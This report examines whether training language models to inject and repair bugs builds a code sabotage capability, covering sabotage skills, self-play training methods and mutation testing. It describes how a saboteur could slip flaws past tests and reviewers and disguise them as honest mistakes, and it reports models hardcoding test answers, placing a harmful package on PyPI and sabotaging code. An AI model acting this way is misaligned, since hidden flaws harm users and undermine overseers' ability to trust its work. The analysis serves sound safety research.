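# Does training models to inject subtle bugs build a code sabotage capability?

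## What code sabotage is and which skills it needs

Code sabotage means deliberately putting a harmful flaw into software while appearing to do honest work. Until recently, only human programmers could do it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them, so researchers have begun to ask whether models could sabotage code too, and how well.

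A recent training method makes that question harder to answer. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to insert bugs into working programs and to repair them, rewarding it for each. After this training, the model scored 10.4 points higher on a standard collection of real repair tasks and 7.8 points higher on a harder one. It also beat a version trained only on repairs, which suggests that practice at inserting bugs makes a model better at fixing them.

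The method was meant to make the model better at repairing bugs, and it did. But the same parameters are trained both to inject bugs and to repair them, so there is no separate bug injector to discard after training. The final model has spent much of its training breaking real software in ways that are hard to fix, and weakening the tests that would have caught the bugs. This practice might also have made it better at planting bugs to cause harm. How much better depends on which skills sabotage requires besides breaking software.

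### Bugs, patches, tests and review

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave in a way its makers didn't intend. Suppose an online bookshop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but the programmer writes the rule as "more than 50". The program handles orders of 49 and 60 euros correctly, but a customer who spends exactly 50 pays for delivery that should have been free. The program doesn't crash, and months may pass before anyone complains.

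Fixing this requires changing one line. Programmers share such changes as patches, which are files that list the lines to remove from a program and the lines to add. A patch can damage a program as easily as repair it, and in the training that Wei and colleagues designed, the bug is written as a patch. The files that a patch changes are called the project's codebase.

A test suite is the set of automated checks that a project runs to see whether its code behaves as intended. Each test feeds the program a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The bookshop's suite might include an order of 30 euros and an order of 80. Both tests pass, and the bug goes undetected because no test uses an order of 50. Any suite checks only a sample of the program's behaviour, and that sample can miss the same cases the programmer overlooked. For example, someone who misread the delivery rule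 when writing the code may well misread it again when writing the tests.

Code review is the other common safeguard. Someone other than the author reads a patch before it is merged, or added to the shared codebase. A reviewer can catch bugs that no test checks for, for instance by comparing the delivery rule with the promise on the shop's website, but may miss them when tired or busy with many other patches. AI models can now review code too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an automated reviewer, based on the company's Claude models, that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

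Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusting the model's parameters so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run tests and reward the patches that pass, so nobody has to supply a worked answer. But training strengthens whatever earned the reward, including habits that the designers never wanted. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a model that learns during training to write the expected test answers into its code, and then does the same in real use. In self-play, the kind of reinforcement learning that Wei and colleagues used, the tasks come from the model itself or from an opponent that trains alongside it.

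### What counts as sabotage

Anthropic has used the word "sabotage" in several senses. *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) treated code sabotage as a model's ability to "insert subtle bugs into codebases over time without detection". The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, written in February 2026, was broader in one respect, because it counted any tampering by a model that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, even if the model does it inadvertently. Two months later, the risk update on Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes" but kept harms that a model causes as a side effect of other misbehaviour. The narrow 2024 sense is the useful one for a question about skill, because causing harm by accident takes none.

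A model inserts a flaw "deliberately" if it does so because of the harm the flaw causes, meaning it would have written something else if the flaw were harmless. This definition doesn't require a view about machine minds. By this standard, the bug injector in self-play does not commit sabotage. It breaks an isolated copy of a program, as instructed, and hides nothing from the people who run the training.

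The hardest distinction to draw is between sabotage and an ordinary mistake, because the code can be identical. A programmer who misread the delivery rule and one who wanted to overcharge customers could type the same line. The difference is in how the line came to be written, which the code doesn't record. An investigator therefore has to look at the instructions a model received, any reasoning it wrote down, or a pattern across many changes.

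Malware is easier to distinguish from code sabotage because its purpose is harm, such as stealing passwords. Anthropic has described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to place a harmful package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most add-on software for the programming language Python. Once someone works out what such a package does, its purpose is clear. A sabotaged bookshop program, by contrast, has a real use and does its job nearly all the time. The distinction is less clear for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. A backdoor is code sabotage if its author works it into otherwise useful code and passes it off as ordinary work.

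Obfuscated code is code that its author has deliberately made hard to read. It isn't always malicious, since some companies obfuscate their programs to protect trade secrets. Sabotage depends on reviewers believing they have understood the code, so obfuscation is a poor way to hide it. Obfuscated code suggests that something is being hidden, and a reviewer who can't follow a patch has good reason to send it back.

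### Four skills

A saboteur has to cause a chosen harmful effect, pass the tests, pass review, and make the flaw look like an honest mistake if someone finds it. A model could be good at some of these skills and poor at others, so it helps to distinguish them.

*Causing a chosen harmful effect* requires understanding a system well enough to predict that a flaw will produce a particular consequence, perhaps only in particular circumstances. This takes more skill than just breaking a program, which anyone can do by deleting half of it. The bookshop bug would be weak sabotage because it only costs a few customers a few euros.

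*Passing the tests* means that the automated checks report nothing wrong. Broadly, a saboteur can either keep the harmful behaviour outside what the tests cover or weaken the tests themselves. Weakening the tests leaves evidence, because the altered tests are part of a patch that someone may read.

To *pass review*, the flaw must get past a reader who knows what the patch is for and can ask why each line is there. This is separate from passing the tests, because a reviewer may question a strange line that breaks no test, and a line that looks fine to a reviewer may still fail when run.

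*Looking like an honest mistake* matters only after someone finds the flaw. An engineer who takes a harmful flaw in a model's code for a slip will correct it and move on. If the flaw looks deliberate, the company has to check the model's other code, and will probably stop using the model until that is done. Passing a flaw off as a mistake therefore makes the saboteur's other flaws less likely to be found and helps it keep its access to the codebase.

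Anthropic's 2024 evaluation was a game in which one model tried to slip bugs past another. To win the full version, the attacking model had to insert several consequential bugs that stayed in the codebase for a simulated two weeks and did not look suspicious enough to prompt further inspection. The game tests whether a model can cause harm and get past a reviewer. It is a weaker test of deniability, because a bug that the defender finds early counts against the attacker however innocent it looks.

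Honest bugs that reach customers usually meet three of the four requirements for sabotage: they pass the tests, they pass review, and they look like mistakes. They don't meet the fourth, which is to have a particular effect that someone intended. This is one reason to take the worry about training seriously, because good repair practice needs realistic bugs, and realistic bugs tend to escape notice. There is also some reason for doubt, because a model could learn to write believable small errors and still be unable to make one do something in particular. Greater damage also makes a flaw harder to hide, since someone is likely to look for the cause sooner.

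### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do unasked. The Mythos Preview risk update rests on this division: for a model to cause harm, it must attempt the harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. As a formula,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

The first factor, how often a model attempts sabotage, depends on its propensity. The second, how often an attempt succeeds, depends on its capability and on the quality of the tests, the reviewers and any monitoring, so the same skill can succeed against one company and fail against another. As an invented example, suppose a model attempts sabotage in one change per million and one attempt in ten succeeds. Then one change in ten million causes harm. Training that made its attempts five times as likely to succeed would raise this to one in two million, without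 making the model more inclined to sabotage.

Capability and propensity also call for different evidence. Researchers measure capability by telling a model to plant a flaw and seeing how well it does, and propensity by giving it ordinary work and seeing whether it plants one anyway. A model that excels at the first kind of test and never misbehaves on the second has the skill but no apparent tendency to use it unprompted. That is somewhat reassuring, but a person could still ask the model to sabotage code. Anthropic's update excludes such intentional misuse from its scope, but an assessment of capability has to consider it because the model would use the same skill in either case.

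Evidence about a model's propensity for sabotage also depends on assumptions about its capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk, partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR agreed that the overall risk was low, but objected that the claim about hidden reasoning was vague about which tasks it covered, and that Anthropic's conclusions about the model's propensities might be overconfident as a result. A clean record is weaker evidence of low propensity when a model is better at hiding what it does. If bug-injection training improves concealment, it therefore weakens this evidence even if the propensity itself doesn't change.

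### Who writes the code in late 2026

These distinctions matter because models now do more than suggest the odd line to a human programmer. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The public evidence for OpenAI is thinner. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports what individual engineers say about their own work, not a company-wide measurement.

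Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar strain across 718 firms: after firms adopted AI coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This suggests that reviewers are still scrutinizing code, but that the careful reading needed to catch a hidden flaw has become scarce. Automated review helps only partly. Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had tried to hide those bugs.

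An undetected flaw can end up in a product, where it affects customers, or in research. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though it works fully autonomously in none of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screens every action they take and blocked about one in 47,000 that month. But an agent can introduce a subtle flaw through an action as ordinary as saving an edited file, so screening would have to cover the code as well as the action.

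By Anthropic's own conservative count, safety research used 12% of the computing power that went to research carried out by AI in a sample week in July. If an agent writes the program that scores a new model for dangerous behaviour, and a bug makes the program undercount failures, the company may release the model or give it more access because of the wrong score. No customer could complain about that bug. Anthropic's risk update gives altered safety research as an example of the harm Anthropic has in mind. METR's review lists sabotaged safety research and code backdoors that help later models among the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered.

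How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes case studies of frontier models sabotaging code, so the behaviour is not purely hypothetical. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the overall sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". By August it had downgraded that rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

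## How models are trained to inject and repair bugs

Models learn to repair bugs by practising on them, but usable bugs are scarce. Each one needs a real program, an environment in which the program runs, and at least one test that fails because of the bug and passes once it is fixed. Public code sites record many old bugs, but most lack a suitable test or a working environment, and building these by hand is slow. Several research teams now create training bugs by breaking programs that already run and have tests, which takes much less work. Their methods differ in how the bug arises and whether the model that makes it learns from doing so, and both differences matter for sabotage.

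### One model in two roles

Wei and colleagues designed Self-play SWE-RL, in which the model that makes the bug does learn from it. They started from Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model built by Meta, where most of the team worked. They used a version that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, so that earlier training of that kind couldn't account for any improvement.

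The two roles differ only in their instructions. As bug injector, the model receives a command line, a text editor and an isolated copy of a project with all the software it depends on. Nobody tells it which tests exist, how to run them or what language the project uses, so it must explore the project to find tests that pass, and then break something that those tests cover.

The most successful version of the training alternates at random between two ways of injecting bugs. Sometimes the injector deletes substantial pieces of code, or whole files, and adjusts the rest so that the program still runs. Other times it searches the project's history and undoes some of the changes, which can bring back bugs that human programmers made and fixed. The program has to keep running in both cases because Wei and colleagues wanted errors in what the program does, not typing errors that stop it from starting.

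### Five files and a series of checks

The injector submits each bug as five files:

- a script that runs the chosen tests
- a list of the test files involved
- a small program that reads the test output and records which tests passed and which failed
- a patch that puts the bug into the project's code
- a second patch that weakens the tests, by removing or loosening some of those that would catch the bug.

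The test-weakening patch makes the injected bug more realistic, because the bugs that survive in real code are the ones that existing tests miss. It also records what the program should do. Suppose the bookshop's suite did include an order of exactly 50 euros. An injector could change the delivery rule and delete that test, and the suite would pass. Restoring the test would then show which behaviour was wrong.

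Software checks each submission by running it. The script must produce a minimum number of passing tests on the original project, and the reading program must interpret those results correctly. The bug patch must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail. Some of those failures must disappear once the test-weakening patch is applied, and that patch may change only test files on the list that exist in the original project.

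A final check prevents an injector from reaching the minimum number of changed files with edits that do nothing. The software restores the changed files one at a time, and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them doesn't make at least one failing test pass. Wei and colleagues call this check inverse mutation testing, after an older technique for measuring how good a test suite is.

All of these checks concern tests and files. They don't measure whether the bug would do any particular damage or whether a person reading the bug patch would notice anything odd, so a patch that empties a whole file can pass.

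### What the solver sees

When a bug passes the checks, the same model takes the solver's role. The software applies the bug patch and the test-weakening patch, then erases the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code. The solver's only description of the task is the test-weakening patch in reverse, which shows the removed or loosened tests in their original form. It has to change the program so that those tests and the other relevant ones pass. Before scoring the result, the software restores every listed test file, so the solver gains nothing by tampering with the tests.

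The solver therefore knows that the program contains a bug and has a precise example of the wrong behaviour. In the bookshop's case, it would read a test that checks for free delivery at 50 euros and look for the delivery rule. Someone reviewing a patch for sabotage has neither piece of information. A bug that the solver usually fails to repair may still be obvious to a reviewer, as a missing file would be, and a bug that is easy to repair once a test points to it may be hard to notice beforehand.

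When the solver fails to repair a bug, it leaves the project in a new broken state that combines the injected bug with its own mistaken changes. Wei and colleagues call these states "higher-order" bugs and give them back to the solver as new tasks. They do this because repairing a deletion is narrow practice, mostly rewriting the missing code, and because real projects seldom have gaps where working code should be. A failed repair is closer to an honest mistake, since the model was trying to write correct code when it made the error. The process stops after one such round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

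### Two opposed rewards

The solver's reward is simple: +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of solver attempts that fully repair the bug:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* if *s* lies between 0 and 1.

With eight attempts at each bug, the rewards come out as follows.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Injector's reward | Solver's average reward |
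|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.325 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| 7 | −0.575 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1 |

The injector earns its highest reward when the solver succeeds exactly once. Each further success lowers the injector's reward by 0.225 and raises the solver's average by 0.25, so the two roles have opposing incentives. But if the solver never succeeds, the injector's reward falls to −0.8, because a bug that nobody can repair may be broken in some uninteresting way and gives the solver nothing to imitate. In principle, the model gets better at both injecting and repairing bugs, although the trained model repaired bugs almost as well when the injector's reward depended only on passing the checks, not on the solve rate.

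### Gains in repair, and where they came from

A standard training run used 512 high-end graphics processors, most of which only generated attempts. Wei and colleagues measured the 10.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues that people have checked, and the 7.8-point gain on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder problems meant to resemble commercial work. The team estimates the noise in such comparisons at around two points on SWE-bench Verified, so the gain there is well beyond chance.

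The benchmark tasks describe each problem in ordinary language, and the solver never saw such descriptions in self-play, so its improvement can't come simply from learning the test's format. Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model with conventional reinforcement learning, using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this version throughout training on both collections of benchmark tasks. A company might therefore choose bug injection because it works better, as well as to avoid the expense of human data.

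To see what each role contributed, Wei and colleagues trained one version of the model on injection alone and another on repair alone. Injection alone made the model worse at repair. Self-play also outperformed repair alone, which is harder to explain because the repair-only version trained on valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs.

Injecting bugs may teach a model things that help with repair, such as which tests cover which code and how the parts of a project depend on each other. Or the benefit may come from the supply of bugs, which keeps changing as the model improves in self-play, whereas the repair-only version trained on a fixed set. Wei and colleagues think both contribute, but their experiment can't separate the two. If the benefit comes from fresh bugs, a separate model could inject them, and the model that people eventually use would never need to practise injection.

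The method of injecting bugs also affected the results. When the instructions simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as altering a starting value. The bookshop bug is an example. Training on these bugs still helped, but less than training on deletions, and mixing deletions with reversals of past code changes helped most. Designers therefore have a reason to make injectors produce better bugs, though in this experiment the better bugs were larger and more varied, not better hidden. All of these scores measure repair, so they don't show how much the model improved at injection.

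### Bugs from models that don't learn to make them

Other teams get their bugs from a model they do not train. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,137 bugs in 128 Python projects for a total of about $1,360. Some came from fixed rules that alter code at random, for example by removing a loop. Others came from a language model, mainly OpenAI's o3-mini, which either added a bug to a function on request or rewrote the function from its description without being asked for a bug. The team also had a model undo past changes by human programmers, and combined simple bugs into more complicated ones. They kept only the candidates that broke at least one test, which was about half of them.

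A different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then tried to repair a selection of the bugs. Yang and colleagues used 5,016 records of its successful repairs to train a third model, a version of Qwen 2.5 Coder with 32 billion parameters. The third model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%, a record at the time for a model whose parameters are public. It saw broken code during training but learned to copy only the repairs. The model that made the bugs learned nothing, so if such training builds a sabotage skill, it does so indirectly.

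Yang and colleagues also compared the kinds of bug by training a smaller model on the same number of repairs of each. The model solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on bugs made by undoing human changes, 8.8% with bugs from rewritten functions and 8.6% with bugs made by rules, but only 5.7% with bugs that a language model had made on request. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the first three results are indistinguishable, but the requested bugs do seem to be worse training material. They were also poorly concealed at first, because o3-mini tended to add comments pointing out its own bugs until the researchers told it not to.

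Synthetic bugs may not be necessary. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes an agent that reached 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on a large collection of real software issues. That is nearly 24 points higher than SWE-smith's agent, but the two started from different models, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the data. In a more controlled comparison from the same paper, a model trained on SWE-smith's bugs did slightly worse than one trained on a much smaller set of real bugs. If real issues can be collected cheaply enough, companies will have less reason to train models on injected bugs.

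Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, wanted to produce natural bugs without waiting for people to make them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to invent and add a new feature to a project while preserving everything that already worked. If the feature broke an existing test, this gave them an unintended bug. If the tests still passed, the model kept changing the code until one failed. For comparison, they also asked the same model to insert bugs deliberately.

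The accidental bugs were harder for strong models to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired them in 41.4% of its attempts, compared with 54.6% for the deliberate bugs and 65.9% for SWE-smith's. GPT-5's success rates followed the same order, but the older GPT-4o did worse on the deliberate bugs (13.4%) than on the accidental ones (18.5%). Size probably explains part of the difference, since the patches that caused accidental bugs changed 4.2 files on average and were about ten times as long as the deliberate ones, so there was far more code to search.

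Accidental bugs seem to be somewhat better practice for models than deliberate ones, but the advantage is small and not entirely consistent. Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on repairs of bugs from existing collections, which brought it to 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Further training on repairs of deliberate bugs left the score unchanged, while the same amount of training on accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. For a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, such training on accidental bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%, but reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2%.

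The types of bug are more informative about sabotage. Most of the bugs Claude Sonnet 4 introduced deliberately fell into two categories, whereas its accidental ones spread across many, in proportions close to those of bugs human programmers made in real projects. This aggregate difference is only weak evidence that the model couldn't imitate honest mistakes, because the instructions asked for bugs that were hard to diagnose, not for bugs that looked natural.

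Sonwane and colleagues point out that training on accidental bugs may become less effective once the model adding the features stops introducing them. They suggest that the student could make its own bugs instead. Deliberate injection does not have this limit, because a more capable injector can keep producing bugs for a more capable solver.

### Injectors that learn alongside the solver

Most of the newer methods train the injector too. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used one 9-billion-parameter model as both injector and solver, and *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Socratic-SWE* introduced a new way for the injector to choose its bugs. A second model reads records of the solver's past attempts and writes notes on recurring mistakes and the repairs that work. The injector receives a project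 and one of these notes, and has to create a bug that exploits the weakness the note describes. Software then checks that the task is well formed, refers to code that exists, gives the same result when run again, and has at least one valid repair.

The injector's reward measures how useful a bug is for training, not how hard it is. Practising on any task pushes the solver's parameters in some direction. Xiao and colleagues estimate that direction for each new bug, and compare it with the direction that would improve the solver on 100 trusted tasks kept aside for this purpose. As a formula,

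injector's reward = *v* × cos θ,

where *v* is 1 for a valid bug and 0 for an invalid one, and θ is the angle between the two directions. The reward is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if practising on the bug would make the solver worse at the trusted tasks.

Three rounds of training, with 12,000 bugs each, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6% to 50.4%. Without the notes, the score reached only 46.2%. When Xiao and colleagues rewarded the injector for difficulty instead of usefulness, the score reached 47.4%, because the solver learns nothing from bugs it never repairs. They also ran Self-play SWE-RL on the same model with the same number of bugs, and the score reached 47.0%.

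Of all these methods, Socratic-SWE comes closest to teaching something a saboteur would want to learn, namely what other programmers get wrong. The model targets its own weaknesses, and a developer might well use that model, or a similar one, to review code. The match is only partial, because the notes describe failures to repair bugs that the solver already knew about, and a reviewer wouldn't necessarily overlook those bugs.

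*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used separate models to inject and repair bugs. The injector and the solver, called the student, both began as the same 30-billion-parameter coding model, but each then learned only from its own rewards. To prepare the injector, the team first reversed successful repairs, so that the repaired program became the starting point and the broken one the goal. A short round of training on these examples was enough for the injector to begin generating bugs. The data for the two tasks are therefore closely related, since anyone with a collection of repairs can turn it into a collection of injections.

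Liang and colleagues found that most injected bugs were useless for training the student. Their reinforcement learning method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the student learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. In a preliminary experiment with four attempts per bug, every attempt failed in 47 of 63 groups and every attempt succeeded in 3, which left only 13 groups the student could learn from. The share of bugs on which every attempt fails depends on the set-up, and was about 35% in a later pool.

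The remedy was to add a stronger model with fixed parameters as a teacher. In the preliminary experiment, the teacher repaired 17 of the 47 hopeless bugs at least once. During training, the student imitates the teacher's repairs of bugs that the student never solved but the teacher solved at least half the time. The student then trains by reinforcement learning on bugs that it solves sometimes, but less often than the teacher. The injector receives a reward of 1 for a valid bug that is suitable for either imitation or reinforcement learning, and 0 for any other valid bug. For most invalid bugs, it receives a penalty of 0.4 or 1.

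On SWE-bench Pro, the student improved from 27.7% to 31.7%. Liang and colleagues also trained the same starting model with their own version of Self-play SWE-RL, but it reached only 29.1%, a gain no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. Wei and colleagues gained far more on the same benchmark, 7.8 points. The difference may be partly due to the starting model, since Wei and colleagues chose one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and partly due to scale, since SWE-growth began with just 101 software issues. Researchers also have less reason to perfect a competitor's method than their own. Self-play probably improves repair, but the benefit varies widely, and none of these teams trained a frontier model.

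Because the injector was a separate model, Liang and colleagues could also test how reinforcement learning had changed it. They had the same student and teacher try to repair bugs that the injector produced before and after this training, and the later bugs were easier. The share that the student repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the teacher's share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. The injector's reward favoured bugs that the student could learn from, and those had to be repairable.

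## Mutation testing and the equivalent-mutant problem

Programmers planted bugs long before language models could. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested adding random errors to a program and keeping their locations secret, so that overconfident programmers would look harder for bugs. The idea came from air defence, where artificial blips kept operators alert through hours of watching radar screens. Soon afterwards Harlan Mills of IBM used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained, a method now called fault seeding.

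Suppose a team plants 20 bugs in a program, and testers then find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If the testers found the same share of real bugs as planted ones, three quarters, the program started with 40 real bugs and still has 10. But if real bugs are harder to find and the testers caught only half of them, 30 remain. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones. The same doubt applies to every other use of planted bugs, including training models on them.

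### From planted bugs to mutants

Mutation testing plants bugs in a program to check how well its tests catch them. Richard Lipton proposed it as a student in 1971 and published the idea with two colleagues in 1978. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. It makes the changes by fixed rules, such as deleting a statement, replacing a plus with a minus, or swapping one comparison for another. It then runs the test suite on every mutant. A mutant is said to be killed if at least one test fails, and to survive if every test passes.

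One common rule turns "at least" into "more than". Applying it to a correct version of the bookshop program produces the delivery bug, and only a test with an order of 50 euros kills this mutant. A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, uses an input for which the change makes a difference, and checks a result that the difference affects.

Many teams measure only line coverage, the share of lines that their tests run. The bookshop's tests with orders of 30 and 80 euros both run the delivery rule, so the rule counts as covered. But tests can run code while checking very little of it. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of model-written tests for a function that decides whether a date is valid. The tests ran every line and took every branch, yet killed only 4% of the mutants. Models asked for high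 coverage tended to try day 0 of a month and days from 2 upwards but skip day 1, so a mutant that rejected the first of April could survive. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a list of mutants to kill and had it repair tests that failed to run, its tests killed about 89% of the mutants in each of two collections of small programs.

A surviving mutant is an altered version of a program that passes all the tests, which to an engineer usually means that a test is missing. Tools generate mutants without any understanding of the program. Google has run mutation testing since 2014 and shows surviving mutants to programmers during code review. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) found that the median code change had one reported surviving mutant when it went to review and none when the programmer merged it. Passing the tests may therefore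 be the easiest of the four skills a saboteur needs, at least where the tests are weak.

The Google data also suggest that tests can get stronger when programmers see mutants. Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million mutants. The more often programmers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the fewer new mutants survived there. Testing didn't grow this way for files where programmers saw only coverage reports. Projects chose whether to use the tool, so this wasn't a randomized experiment, but the researchers checked several other explanations, such as larger code changes, and none fitted the data.

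### Two assumptions

Nobody wants tests that only catch artificial bugs. The case for mutation testing depends on two assumptions that connect mutants to real ones.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) used this hypothesis in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* to argue that tests can show a program is correct. Let P be a competent programmer's program, and let Φ be the set of programs close to P. By the hypothesis, Φ contains at least one correct program. Suppose that P passes a set of tests, and that every program in Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different result on at least one of them. Then P must be correct. If it weren't, the correct program in Φ would give a different result from P on some test, and P would have failed that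 test.

Φ is usually far too large to check. The second assumption, which *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) called the coupling effect, is that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. If so, it is enough to check the simplest members of Φ, which are the mutants.

Budd and colleagues proved that this works for one restricted kind of program, a decision table, which lists what to do under different combinations of yes-or-no conditions. A table with *n* conditions and *m* rules has at most 2*nm* mutants of the kind they considered, and one test is enough to kill each mutant that can be killed. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, that makes at most 400 tests, compared with more than a million possible combinations of answers. The proof requires every rule to lead to a different set of actions. The coupling effect is only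 a tendency, because without that requirement Budd and colleagues found two tables that gave the same results on a set of tests that killed all of one table's mutants, but behaved differently on another input.

Both assumptions were made with honest programmers in mind. A sabotaged program can still satisfy the competent programmer hypothesis, because it may differ from a correct program by only one line. The coupling effect is less likely to hold. It describes unintentional errors, whereas a saboteur who picks a flaw because the tests miss it is looking for exceptions to the effect.

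### Whether mutants behave like real bugs

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known test of the coupling effect. They collected 357 real bugs that programmers had fixed in five Java programs, and made 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they compared the test suite with and without a test that exposes the bug. If adding this test also killed mutants that the other tests had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants.

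By this measure, 262 of the bugs, or 73%, were coupled to at least one mutant. Another 32 would have needed stronger or additional mutation rules, such as one that swaps two inputs to a function. Just and colleagues could not think of a suitable rule for the remaining 63. Coverage accounts for part of the 73%, since a test that runs new lines will probably kill mutants there whatever else it does. The added test killed extra mutants in 94% of cases when it ran new lines and in 59% when it didn't.

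Petrović and colleagues found much the same at Google, where they studied 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 1,043 of them, about 70%, mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant in the affected code, and the tests added with the fix killed that mutant. A programmer who had written a test for the mutant might well have found the bug. The team examined 50 of the remaining bugs by hand and found no obvious mutation rule for 23. Some of these were subtle configuration changes. Others were specification mistakes, which mutation testing can't detect because it measures how thoroughly the tests check an algorithm but not whether it is the right algorithm.

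Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, are more sceptical. They point out that a larger test suite tends to kill more mutants and find more real bugs because it contains more tests, and that Just and colleagues hadn't allowed for this. When Papadakis and colleagues compared suites of the same size, the correlation between killing mutants and finding real bugs was weak. However, the suites that killed the most mutants found significantly more real bugs than randomly chosen suites of the same size.

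These results are compatible. Most real bugs have at least one mutant that can substitute for them, but in the data that Papadakis and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real bugs under study. The rest add noise to the correlation. Killing mutants is therefore useful for improving tests, but the share killed is only a crude measure for comparing them.

A planted bug can also look like a human error without behaving like one. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, compared the text of planted and real bugs and also their behaviour. They measured behaviour by the tests that fail. If A is the set of tests that fail because of the real bug, and B the set that fail because of the planted one, then

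similarity = (number of tests in both A and B) ÷ √(number in A × number in B).

If the real bug makes two tests fail and the planted bug makes those two and one other fail, the similarity is 2 ÷ √6, or about 0.82. A planted bug counted as a match only if the similarity was 1, meaning exactly the same tests failed.

A conventional tool that changes code by simple rules matched 65% of the real bugs. A tool that reverses common human fixes matched 76%, and one built on a small language model matched 61%. The fourth tool, trained on about 787,000 human bug fixes, matched only 10%, partly because it produced far fewer mutants. Across the tools, how closely a mutant's text resembled a real bug did not predict how similarly it behaved.

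Bugs used for repair practice need to behave like real ones, and bugs made by crude mechanical edits often do. But whether a saboteur can pass a flaw off as an honest mistake depends on how the code looks to someone reading it, and none of these studies tested that on human readers.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conventional software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically checked whether mutants of deep-learning programs behave like real faults. AI companies use such programs to train their models, so the assumption that mutants behave like real faults has the least support in some of the code where sabotage would matter most.

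### Mutation scores and equivalent mutants

The mutation score measures how well a test suite detects mutants. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program on every input, and since no test can kill them, they shouldn't count against the tests. These are called equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ non-equivalent mutants.

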